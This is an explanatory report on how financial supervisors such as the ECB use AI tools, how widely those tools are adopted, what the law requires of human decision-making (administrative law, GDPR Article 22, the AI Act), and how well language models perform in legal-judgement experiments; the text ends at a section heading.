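# Human judgement and automation in AI-assisted supervision by public authorities

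## What supervisors do and where AI enters their work

A supervisory authority is a public body that oversees firms or people whose failures would harm others. Examples include bank supervisors, securities regulators, food inspectors and labour inspectorates. Supervision is ongoing. The authority decides who may enter a trade, monitors and inspects them while they operate, and orders changes or imposes penalties when they fall short. Legislators make the underlying rules and courts hear disputes, while the supervisor enforces the rules, often acting before anything has gone wrong.

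Much of this work is reading. A bank sends its supervisor financial returns, board minutes, recovery plans, audit reports and letters, and staff have to find the parts that matter. Authorities have long used software to help. Any software that an authority uses in its own supervisory work, including AI, is called suptech. Older suptech consisted of databases, dashboards and statistical models. Newer tools use generative AI, which writes text in answer to a request, and some authorities have begun to build AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps without instruction at each one.

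Banking supervision in the euro area is a well-documented example. Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has shared the work with national authorities through the Single Supervisory Mechanism. According to its annual report on supervision in 2025, the ECB directly supervises 112 banks as of January 2026. National authorities supervise the many smaller ones.

### One bank, from licence to sanction

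At every stage of a bank's life, from the application to open it onward, the supervisor gathers information, assesses it against a standard, and makes decisions that change the bank's position or commit the authority to act. These three kinds of work overlap in practice, but it helps to distinguish them because authorities have adopted software for them at very different speeds.

The investors begin by applying for a licence, with papers on ownership, governance, business plan, internal controls and projected finances. The authority gathers information by checking that the file is complete and looking up what it already holds on the owners. It assesses whether the plan is viable and the owners are sound, then decides whether to grant the licence. The ECB received 14 licence applications in 2025, and one applicant withdrew after a negative assessment, before the ECB had made a final decision.

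The bank's proposed directors must also pass a fit-and-proper assessment. The supervisor collects a questionnaire and supporting records on each candidate, then weighs them against five criteria, including experience, time commitment and conflicts of interest. In 2025 the ECB received 1,672 such cases from the banks it directly supervises and took 113 days on average to finish one. It had concerns in about 41% of assessments but attached conditions or other provisions to only about 9% of decisions. In 30 cases the bank withdrew its candidate once a refusal looked likely. An assessment can therefore end a candidacy before there is a formal decision for a person to sign, which matters when software contributes to the assessment.

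Once the bank opens, supervisors start monitoring it. They receive regular returns on its capital, loans and liquidity, and they also follow market prices and news. They compare the bank with its peers and score its risks, which the ECB does through its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. Some of the resulting decisions are visible, such as a demand for more capital, but the bank is never told about others. *High expectation but low integration* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026) describes supervision as a cycle that starts with a plan based on priorities and available staff, and in which each stage can feed back into the others. Supervisors have to choose which banks get attention each year, and a bank low on the list may go a long time without a close look.

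If the bank is chosen, inspectors visit and gather information by requesting documents, questioning staff and pulling sample loan files. They then write up their findings. A finding states that something falls short and how badly, so it is an assessment, even when it reads like a plain fact. Supervisors discuss the findings with the bank before deciding what to do, and the two sides may agree a plan whose progress the supervisor tracks. Ordinary automation has already changed this stage. The ECB's core system now lets banks confirm online that they have fixed a problem, so minor findings close faster.

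Supervisors use corrective measures to address severe weaknesses. In 2025, the ECB imposed legally binding measures on banks where its inspections had found such weaknesses, and it reserves enforcement for banks that leave old deficiencies unfixed. Supervisors gather information by checking what the bank has fixed, and they assess how much risk remains. Their decision usually involves discretion, which is the legal freedom to choose whether to act and which measure to take.

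Sanctions are the last stage of supervision. The authority collects evidence of a breach, assesses how serious it was and who was to blame, and decides on a penalty. It can also withdraw the bank's licence. In 2025, national authorities started withdrawal proceedings against two smaller banks. One was insolvent, and the other's problems included serious breaches of money-laundering rules. A bank that objects to an ECB decision can ask an internal board to review it. The board gave five opinions in 2025, three of them on sanctions and enforcement, and each time it proposed keeping the content of the decision unchanged.

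The ECB counted 2,549 decisions about individual supervised entities in 2025, nearly half of them on the fitness of managers. Heads of work units adopted 1,395 under delegated powers. The other 1,154 went through the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, under a procedure in which a draft from the Supervisory Board stands unless the Council objects. The total includes 128 operations that the ECB approved by letting a legal deadline pass. At this volume, the people with the power to decide depend heavily on files that others have prepared, and AI is used in preparing those files.

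### The ECB's tools

One of the ECB's representatives on its Supervisory Board, Machado (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, described what its main tools do.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Where it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Supervisory data that used to sit in separate systems | One store in which supervisors can combine datasets | Monitoring |
| Delphi | Market indicators and social media information | A dashboard of emerging risks, by bank and for the sector | Monitoring |
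| Navi | Ownership and funding relationships within and between groups | Network diagrams of those relationships | Monitoring |
| Athena | Millions of pages of documents | Search results and summaries, with visible sources | Every stage |
| Heimdall | Banks' fit-and-proper questionnaires | Translations and highlighted passages | Assessment of managers |
| Medusa | Documents on supervisory findings and measures | Search results, reports, charts and statistics | Inspection, findings and corrective measures |

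Agora is mostly data infrastructure, which matters because any AI system's answers are only as good as the data it can reach. Athena has changed the most. The ECB added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, during 2025, and had assistants for data queries and document reviews available by the time of its annual report. These tools sit around a central system, IMAS, which routes tasks and stores the record. Chiu and Prenio report that IMAS supports more than 70% of the ECB's supervisory processes. They also report that in February 2026 the ECB launched a first version of the SSM Cockpit, a single entry point to IMAS, the dashboards and the AI assistants.

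Heimdall is the clearest example of how the ECB divides work between AI and supervisors. When a bank proposes a director, it submits a questionnaire, perhaps in a language the responsible supervisor does not read. Heimdall translates the answers where needed and highlights passages for review. The supervisor then examines the case, asks the bank for more information if necessary, and proposes an outcome. Machado told his audience that "Heimdall does not decide," which accurately describes the formal arrangement, but highlighting is still a form of selection. A supervisor with many files could easily give the marked passages more attention than the rest, and a problematic answer that the tool failed to mark might then pass without anyone having judged it harmless.

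Machado warned of a related danger, that staff may come to accept AI output routinely and lose the ability to challenge it. He also warned about AI reviewing bank documents that AI had written. He was confident about the benefits, and ranked the gain in depth and consistency above the time saved. He gave no measurements of either, so for now this is a senior official's judgement of his own institution's tools.

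As Machado describes them, none of the six tools issues a decision. They gather, sort and display information, and a few do some assessment. The trend is towards tools that do more. In the programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026), one session title described Athena's assistants as "purpose-built agents for every supervisory task". The title expresses an ambition and does not show how many tasks the agents now perform, or how much of each task they do.

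### How far use has gone

*Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, provides the most useful baseline. It reports a survey of 42 financial authorities about generative AI, conducted between January and March 2025. Thirty-two were experimenting with it, developing it or using it for supervision, but only 12 of those were already using it. Only one authority had made a tool a required step in a supervisory process. Elsewhere, staff mostly chose when to use the tools. The respondents belonged to an informal network for authorities interested in supervisory technology (suptech), so the figures may well overstate adoption among supervisors as a whole.

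Most of the tools in use handled basic document work: summarising, translating, extracting key facts and drafting. The drafts Prenio lists include inspection reports and supervisory decision documents, often written with public products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. AI was therefore contributing to the text of decisions even at the stage the survey classed as most basic, although a person still made the decision.

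The tools under development did more of the assessment. One authority had built an application for payment firms' compliance reports, which outside auditors send as scans, slides and tables. The software extracts the text, summarises it by topic and grades the firm's compliance. Supervisors use the results to choose firms for examination or enforcement. Another authority was working on a tool that would read board minutes and report how far each director dominated the discussion. A third was developing a checker for recovery plans, the documents in which large banks set out how they would survive a crisis. It looks for required elements, classifies them, gives reasons and flags points for further review, but supervisors make the final evaluation.

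Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI use has grown, but their estimates of the increase differ. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, based on the trade journal's 2026 benchmarking exercise, nine of 35 institutions reported no AI use, which leaves about three-quarters using it, up from 24.2% a year earlier. Summarising was the most common application. Chiu and Prenio's survey of 43 authorities, conducted between February and April 2026, suggests a much smaller increase. Almost half of the authorities with at least partly connected information systems used generative AI for supervision, against a fifth of those without. Together, that is roughly 15 of the 43, compared with 12 of 42 a year before.

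Both results can be right. Central Banking asked about AI tools of any kind, so an authority whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot could count as a user. Having an application built for supervision is a stricter test. The groups of respondents were also small and different, so a change from one year to the next may partly reflect who answered.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), drew on a larger group of 130 central banks and financial regulators. Nearly half were still exploring AI or had barely touched it, a third were running pilots, and about a fifth had gone further. Wealth made a large difference: 31% of regulators in advanced economies were scaling up their use, against 9% in emerging and developing ones. The breakdown by task is more revealing than the averages:

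| Task | Fully deployed | In pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance and detection of misconduct | 9% | 22% |
| Supervision and inspection processes | 5% | 19% |
| Fit-and-proper checks | 6% | 9% |

Regulators use AI most where they have large amounts of data to sift, and pilots outnumber finished systems at every stage. They use it little in licensing, and the Cambridge Centre suggests two reasons. Beyond minimum requirements such as capital, the criteria for a licence are largely qualitative, which leaves little objective material to train a system on, and a refused applicant will demand an explanation.

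Chiu and Prenio describe an unnamed authority that has gone much further, deploying an AI agent for regulatory applications. The agent checks that a submission is complete and pulls data about the applicant to test it against other requirements. Then it "initiates or endorses" the next step, which may be returning the submission for revision, sending it to a supervisor, or approving it. Returning an incomplete form is close to clerical work, but approving an application is a decision if the agent's approval takes effect by itself. Chiu and Prenio's wording could also mean that the agent only endorses and a person confirms, which would be a much more ordinary arrangement. They add that such an agent needs connected systems for data, analysis and workflow. Only eight of their 43 authorities fully had these, which will slow the adoption of similar agents for a while.

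Since the summer of 2026, the news has mostly been about supervisors building AI tools. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) listed the UK's Financial Conduct Authority among the regulators developing their own agents and linked the trend to difficulties in hiring. At the ECB's September conference, the Finnish financial supervisor presented an agentic tool for navigating regulation, and the Austrian central bank presented one that speeds up committee work. In November, supervisors warned in Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) that such tools must be properly integrated into the organisation. In early December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. These reports show what supervisors are doing and intend to do, but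 contain little on how well the tools work.

All of these counts concern financial authorities, so they do not show how far food, labour or environmental inspectorates have adopted AI. The pace there may differ, because inspecting a kitchen or a building site still requires a visit, whereas a bank's paperwork arrives electronically.

### The person and the loop

Three terms describe how people and software share the work in a step, and official documents often fail to distinguish them clearly. *Human-in-the-loop* means a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. *Human-on-the-loop* means the system acts by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Human oversight* is monitoring by someone who has the knowledge, time and authority to notice errors and stop or change the outcome.

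Heimdall is a human-in-the-loop tool because its highlights have no effect until a supervisor acts on the file. An agent that returned incomplete applications by itself while an official watched the queue would be human-on-the-loop. Either arrangement can exist without real oversight. An official who approves two hundred outputs in a morning, or who lacks the standing to reject any, is still in the loop. Machado seems to have had this problem in mind when he promised that, for material output affecting banks, human judgement would be at the heart of the work and "not merely 'in the loop'".

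Few supervisors dispute that they must keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them. In a contribution to the Cambridge report, World Bank staff describe a consensus on this among authorities in emerging and developing economies. But this principle covers only the final decision about a bank, which follows many other steps. A person or a program has already ranked the banks for inspection, marked passages in the questionnaire, graded the finding and drafted the letter. An authority that adopts AI has to decide for each of these steps whether software may complete it and who is responsible for the result.

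## Finding out what the law requires a person to decide

No statute lists the supervisory decisions that a person must take. An authority has to work this out from several bodies of law, and a decision can satisfy one while breaching another. Administrative law is the place to start, because it governs every decision, whether or not software was involved. The special rules on full automation come next, then data protection law, which protects individuals, and finally the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for particular kinds of tool. An authority that starts with the AI Act may find that its tool is not covered by the strictest rules and stop there, even though the decision is unlawful under administrative law.

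### The duties that apply to every decision

A statute gives a supervisory power to a particular body, and someone else can exercise it only if the law allows delegation, so the authority needs to know whose decision it is. In English law, officials may usually decide in a minister's name. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), partly because ministers could not decide everything themselves, and partly because a minister who left a decision to an unsuitable official would have to answer for it in Parliament. One could argue that a minister answers for unsuitable software in the same way, but that analogy is untested. An authority would not need to rely on it if a statute expressly allowed software to make the decision.

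The ECB's written delegation decisions give power to people who hold certain posts, and not to the software those people use.

The next question is how the authority reached its decision. For the ECB, the main rules are in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, and in the 2013 regulation that gave the ECB its supervisory tasks. National supervisors follow their own procedural codes, which usually contain similar duties.

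One of these is to examine the case carefully and impartially. The EU's Court of Justice applied it in *Technische Universität München* (1991), a dispute about import duty on an electron microscope. The European Commission had refused an exemption on the advice of a group of experts, and it admitted that it always followed the group because it had no other source of information. The Court held that such a group had to include people with the necessary technical knowledge, found that this one did not, and declared the refusal invalid. An authority that always follows an AI tool whose output it cannot check is in much the same position as the Commission was.

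The authority must also hear the party before it takes a decision against them. The ECB may base a decision only on objections that the parties have been able to comment on, and its procedural rules normally give them two weeks to do so. If software finds a damaging fact in an old document or a news feed, and that fact helps support the decision, the authority must tell the party about it. Someone must then consider the reply while still open to changing the outcome.

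An authority with discretion may adopt a policy on how to use it, but it may not apply the policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a gas company sought investment grants for cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry had a policy of paying nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A risk score with a cut-off works much like the £25 rule. It is lawful as a guide, provided that a firm just over the cut-off can put its case to someone who is free to depart from the score.

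Finally, the authority must give reasons, so that the affected party can judge whether to challenge the decision and a court can review it. The ECB has to state the material facts and legal grounds on which its decision rests. Generative AI causes the most trouble here, because a language model can write a fluent justification for either outcome. If an official chooses the result and the model then supplies arguments the official never considered, the letter doesn't give the actual reasons for the decision. Machado promised that when a tool proposes a paragraph for a letter, supervisors will always have the reasoning behind it at hand. That helps them check the draft, but the law requires the authority to state its own reasoning, which it must have worked out before the reasons are written.

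### Three legal answers to full automation

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate an administrative act, with no official looking at the decision, only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an area of judgement that the courts leave to the authority.

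The need for a legal provision probably prevents the automation of more supervisory decisions than the ban on automating discretion does, although the ban gets most of the attention. German courts normally decide for themselves whether an authority has correctly applied a vague term such as "reliable". A decision about a manager's reliability can therefore take a great deal of judgement and still involve no margin of assessment in the legal sense. Even then, the authority may not automate the decision unless a legal provision permits it. Section 24 of the Act also requires an authority using automation to take account of relevant facts the party provides that the automated process would miss. Section 35a covers only full automation, so it does not address an official who signs whatever the program proposes.

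Australia's leading case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), arose from a mistake. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large interest charge. A tax officer entered details into a template but did not check the letter the system produced, which offered to settle the debt for a lump sum that appeared to include the interest. Mr Pintarich paid the lump sum, but the tax office later demanded the interest, saying it had never decided to waive the charge.

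Two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, followed by an outward act that expresses it, and nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt as decisions without human mental processes became ordinary.

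The majority's test harmed a man who had relied on an official letter, because it let the authority avoid being bound by its own computer's output. It had this effect even though it appears to protect people. A supervised firm that acts on an automated approval faces the same risk. Australia's parliament has avoided the problem in some fields. The Migration Act, for example, allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats the results as the minister's own.

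The US federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 has no rule on automated decisions, so whether a person must decide depends on the kind of proceeding. Removing a bank director against their will normally involves a formal hearing. The Act requires the agency itself, one or more of its members or an administrative law judge to preside, which leaves little room for full automation. Most other decisions are informal, and for these the courts ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave an explanation that connects the facts to its choice, the standard the Supreme Court set out in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). An automated decision could in principle meet this standard if the agency can explain it.

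The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not normally question officials about how they reached their decisions. Token review is therefore hard to expose, because a challenger can rarely ask whether the person who signed considered the evidence.

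### Data protection law and the individual

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals more directly. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A supervisor can rarely use the first two, so in practice it needs a law that authorises the decision. The ECB and other EU bodies must follow an almost identical rule in Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725.

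Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an authority merely adds an official at the end. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must look at all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA declined to explain her score in full, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It was concerned that if only the refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the lender often could not give one.

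It is uncertain how far this applies within a supervisory authority. SCHUFA was a separate company, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. When a supervisor's own staff produce and use a rating, one body is responsible for both steps. Still, the Court's reasoning suggests that if an unfavourable rating nearly always leads to an unfavourable decision, the authority should expect a challenger to argue that the rating was itself the decision.

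In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a description of every technical step would be enough. Showing her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. An authority that buys a scoring tool should therefore make sure the contract gives it enough information to explain individual results.

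These protections belong to natural persons (human beings). A bank that an algorithm marks as risky cannot rely on Article 22, however serious the consequences, and has to use administrative law instead. Article 22 does protect a person whom the bank proposes as a director. Sole traders count as natural persons, so data protection law matters more to inspectorates that deal with many small businesses, such as cafés or one-person building firms.

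In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the national version of Article 22 with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. This puts into statute much of what European guidance had already said about token reviewers. The Act is also more permissive than EU law, because it generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must receive information and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An EU authority, by contrast, must find a legal basis before it automates such a decision.

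### The AI Act's idea of oversight

The GDPR and the AI Act give people different roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as requiring a person without whom no decision is made, which they compare to a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires people who can step in and correct a system, which they compare to a switch. On their account, a compulsory signature is always a gate, however routine it has become, and does not by itself satisfy Article 14.

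Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence points to a different answer. A provider could meet this modest demand with a warning and some training, even if neither changed how anyone behaves. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and even there it allows exceptions.

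The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for a supervisor because a dispute over a decision can last for years. They must tell individuals when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. A supervisor that builds its own tool will usually be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

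All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and most supervisory tools are probably not high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses, including recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and law enforcement, but has no entry for financial supervision. The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May. The draft carries less weight than the Act, but it shows how the Commission interprets the list.

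According to the draft, classification depends on what a system is for, and adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a system low-risk. A listed use that refers to natural persons does not cover a tool that assesses only companies. The draft also interprets law enforcement narrowly, as work on criminal offences. This excludes administrative work, including financial intelligence units' administrative analysis under money-laundering law. An authority with both criminal and administrative powers has to look at what each tool is for.

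The line between administrative and criminal work can be hard to draw in financial supervision. The draft excludes administrative offences but notes that a national label does not settle whether an offence is criminal. Courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. In *Garlsson Real Estate* (2018), the Court of Justice applied those criteria to a large Italian administrative fine for market manipulation and indicated that it was criminal in nature for the purposes of the rule against double punishment. A securities regulator that uses AI to profile traders it may fine heavily should not assume that the administrative label keeps the tool out of the high-risk category.

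The Act exempts a tool within a listed use if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has completed, checks for departures from past decision patterns, or does preparatory work. The European Commission reads these exemptions strictly. Sorting documents into fixed folders counts as procedural, but ranking them or marking some as more useful than others does not. A tool can give an official the relevant legal provisions as preparatory work, but not recommend an outcome in the particular case. The exemptions do not apply if the system profiles individuals. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the draft treats linked components that together influence a decision as one system, including AI agents that work together.

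The table applies this reading to the kinds of tool that supervisors use or are building.

| Supervisory task | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking banks for inspection from their financial returns | Not high-risk | It assesses companies, and the use is not on the list |
| Returning incomplete licence applications | Not high-risk | Even within a listed use, the draft accepts this as a procedural task |
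| Finding relevant law and internal guidance for a case | Not high-risk | It supplies general information and does not evaluate the case |
| Comparing finished decisions with earlier ones | Not high-risk if it does not evaluate individual staff | It checks completed work, and a person decides what any difference means |
| Profiling a suspected trader in a criminal investigation | High-risk | It profiles an individual for law enforcement |
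| Evaluating a proposed bank director | Unsettled | It evaluates a person for a post, but on behalf of a supervisor and not an employer |

The last row matters most for banking supervision. Annex III covers systems for the "recruitment or selection" of people, including those that evaluate candidates. A supervisor can argue that this excludes its assessments of bank directors, because the bank selects them and the authority only checks them. A candidate can argue that an evaluation which may end an appointment affects a career in the same way whoever carries it out. The candidate's reading fits the purpose of the rule, although the supervisor's fits the wording slightly better.

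Machado said in October 2025 that most of the ECB's uses, such as search, translation and classification, fall outside the highest risk categories. That is plausible for most of them, but Heimdall's highlighting of questionnaires is less clear, because under the draft, marking some material as more useful goes beyond a procedural task. This would matter only if assessing directors counts as a listed use.

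Supervisors have time to resolve such doubts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed in July as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring their older high-risk systems into compliance by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A supervisor should not rely on the 2030 date for a tool built on a language model, since replacing the model could well count as a significant change.

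The same regulation lets organisations process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary and with safeguards, to find and correct bias in AI systems outside the high-risk category too. The European Parliament and Council allowed this because they noted that biased scoring of applications for public permits and licences can restrict people's rights. An authority now has a clearer legal basis for checking whether its licensing tool treats applicants of different ethnic origins equally.

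### One refusal, tested against each rule

A bank proposes a new director. The supervisor's software reads her questionnaire and the supervisor's records, and finds that a foreign regulator fined a company she managed six years ago. It rates her against the fit-and-proper criteria, recommends refusal and drafts the letter, which an official signs. Whether the refusal is lawful depends largely on what the official did before signing.

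The official must have the power to refuse. A delegation may cover routine approvals but reserve refusals for a higher body, in which case the official's signature on a refusal is worthless, however careful the review was. The official then has to check the finding against its source. The software may have connected the candidate with the fine because her name appears in the company's records for that year, when she joined after the breach and was hired to deal with it.

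She and the bank can point this out only if the authority tells them about the fine and what it infers from it. If the software then condenses their four-page reply into two lines for the official and leaves out the date she joined, the authority has received her defence without considering it. The final letter should address her answer and explain why it did not persuade the authority. The refusal can also be challenged if the software recommends rejection for any fine within ten years and officials always follow the recommendation, because the authority has then turned its discretion into a fixed rule.

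Under German law, the signature probably takes the case outside section 35a because the act is not fully automated, but the other duties remain. *Pintarich* would be a bigger problem for an official who releases a batch of letters without opening them, because nobody would have reached a conclusion about this candidate. An official who reads the draft and agrees with it has reached a conclusion, even if too quickly. A US court would look for support for the decision in the record and would probably not let the candidate question the official about how long the review took.

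Under data protection law, the review itself matters more. The refusal has legal or similarly significant effects on a natural person, so Article 22, or its equivalent for the ECB, applies if the official added nothing of substance. An official who read the underlying record, considered her reply and could have approved her took a real part in the decision. If the official signed the draft unread, the decision was in substance automated, and it was unlawful unless a law permitted that. The official's role would be judged the same way under the UK test, but even an automated refusal could stand if the authority had provided the required safeguards and had not relied on sensitive data.

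If evaluating directors counts as a listed use, the AI Act's duties will also apply from December 2027. None of the exemptions would then apply, because the software profiles the candidate by assessing her reliability from her personal data, and it goes beyond preparation by recommending an outcome in her case. The authority could much more easily defend a tool that only improved the wording of a refusal after an official had assessed the candidate and settled the reasons. The two tools might produce almost identical letters, so the authority needs a record of whether the official's judgement came before the draft.

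The official might instead warn the bank informally, and the bank might withdraw its candidate before anyone signs a decision. Most of the duties described here apply to formal decisions, so there may be nothing for the candidate to challenge. She could argue from *SCHUFA* that the software's rating was itself the decision because everyone acted on it, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree. To avoid this problem, an authority can apply the same checks before it gives the warning. It can have an official verify the damaging facts, tell the candidate what they are, and consider her answer while the appointment is still open.

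## Separating judgements that need a person from tasks that do not

Within legal limits, an authority can often choose whether an official or a program completes a step. People who want an official to do it usually make one of two claims. The capability claim is that software cannot make the judgement well. The authority claim is that software should not make it, however well it performs.

These claims need different support because a test can refute the capability claim, whereas the authority claim concerns who has the standing to impose a decision on somebody else, which no test can settle. Even a result that supports the capability claim today may not hold for the next model. A retired supervisor with forty years' experience might judge a bank better than the official who now supervises it, but she cannot withdraw its licence. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article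 on using AI to interpret legal texts, similarly argues that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that turning them into a legitimate act of interpretation takes something more.

Arguments about AI often move from a claim about what it can do to a claim about what role it should have. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, described something in human judging that AI "by its nature, cannot replicate", and concluded that AI should support judges without replacing them. That conclusion depends on a limit to AI's ability, so it weakens as AI improves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, found it plausible that people still caught errors that machines missed, but they expected this argument to weaken and looked for a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines improved.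 If an authority keeps officials in a task only because the software makes mistakes, it will have no reason to keep them once the mistakes stop.

### How well current models judge legal cases

The most direct evidence on capability comes from courts, because researchers can give a model the same file that judges received. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The file had four versions, in which precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant either regretted the violence or ridiculed the court.

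GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, whereas about 40% of the judges did. Only about eight judges saw each version, so that percentage is imprecise, but across the experiment sympathy influenced the judges' decisions and precedent had no measurable effect. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Law students who took the same test decided much more like the model than like the judges.

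A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a routine one. A woman is severely injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies. In Wyoming, a fixed rule selects the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the original experimenters took to be the state where both people lived.

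GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each reached the outcome that the experimenters had defined as correct in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had taken the test did so 52% of the time. Older models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

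Some judges made mistakes, most often about where the injured woman lived. Others may have been avoiding an outcome they thought unjust. Only 31% applied the cap, although 46% should have done so under the experimenters' reading of the law, and the gap was wider under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran doubt that all the unexpected answers in South Dakota were errors, because the standard gives judges some discretion. The judges also had just 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. The judges' 52% score therefore probably understates how well judges apply the law. The models' perfect scores show that they can apply a clear rule to agreed facts.

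Proportionality is harder. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The model nearly always went through all four steps, even without being told to. Senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's and gave it between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. They found the largest shortcomings in the last step, where the Court weighs the interference against its purpose.

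One case concerned a Turkish prisoner whose post included printouts and photocopies. The Court accepted that checking large amounts of such paper would put an unreasonable burden on prison staff. GPT-5.4 missed this point, perhaps partly because it had not seen the parties' submissions. It predicted the outcome correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, while always guessing "violation" would have been correct in 77%. Its better-reasoned answers were no more likely to be correct, so a supervisor cannot assume that a recommendation is sound because the analysis behind it is thorough.

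Supervisors also have to hear arguments from parties with very unequal resources. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed. They had four models write arguments for each side and 20 model set-ups act as judges. They assigned the sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits had counted. When the strongest and weakest advocates met, the stronger one won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Large commercial models were generally harder to sway. The study did not test human judges, who presumably also favour good advocates, so it does not show that people would do better. But it suggests that a bank with expensive lawyers could gain an advantage over a small payments firm if a model decided both cases.

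Findings of this kind go out of date quickly. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) concluded that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and did not match people's. But GPT-5 gave the same answers in the car accident case even after Posner and Saran changed the prompt to tell it that it was in an experiment. That case involved a clear rule, which is an easier test of stability than a disputed phrase, but the newer models do seem to have improved, and developers have released stronger ones since these experiments. An authority can reasonably keep a model away from proportionality decisions today because of what Raina and colleagues found, but it should not expect that reason to last.

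### A payments firm with weak controls

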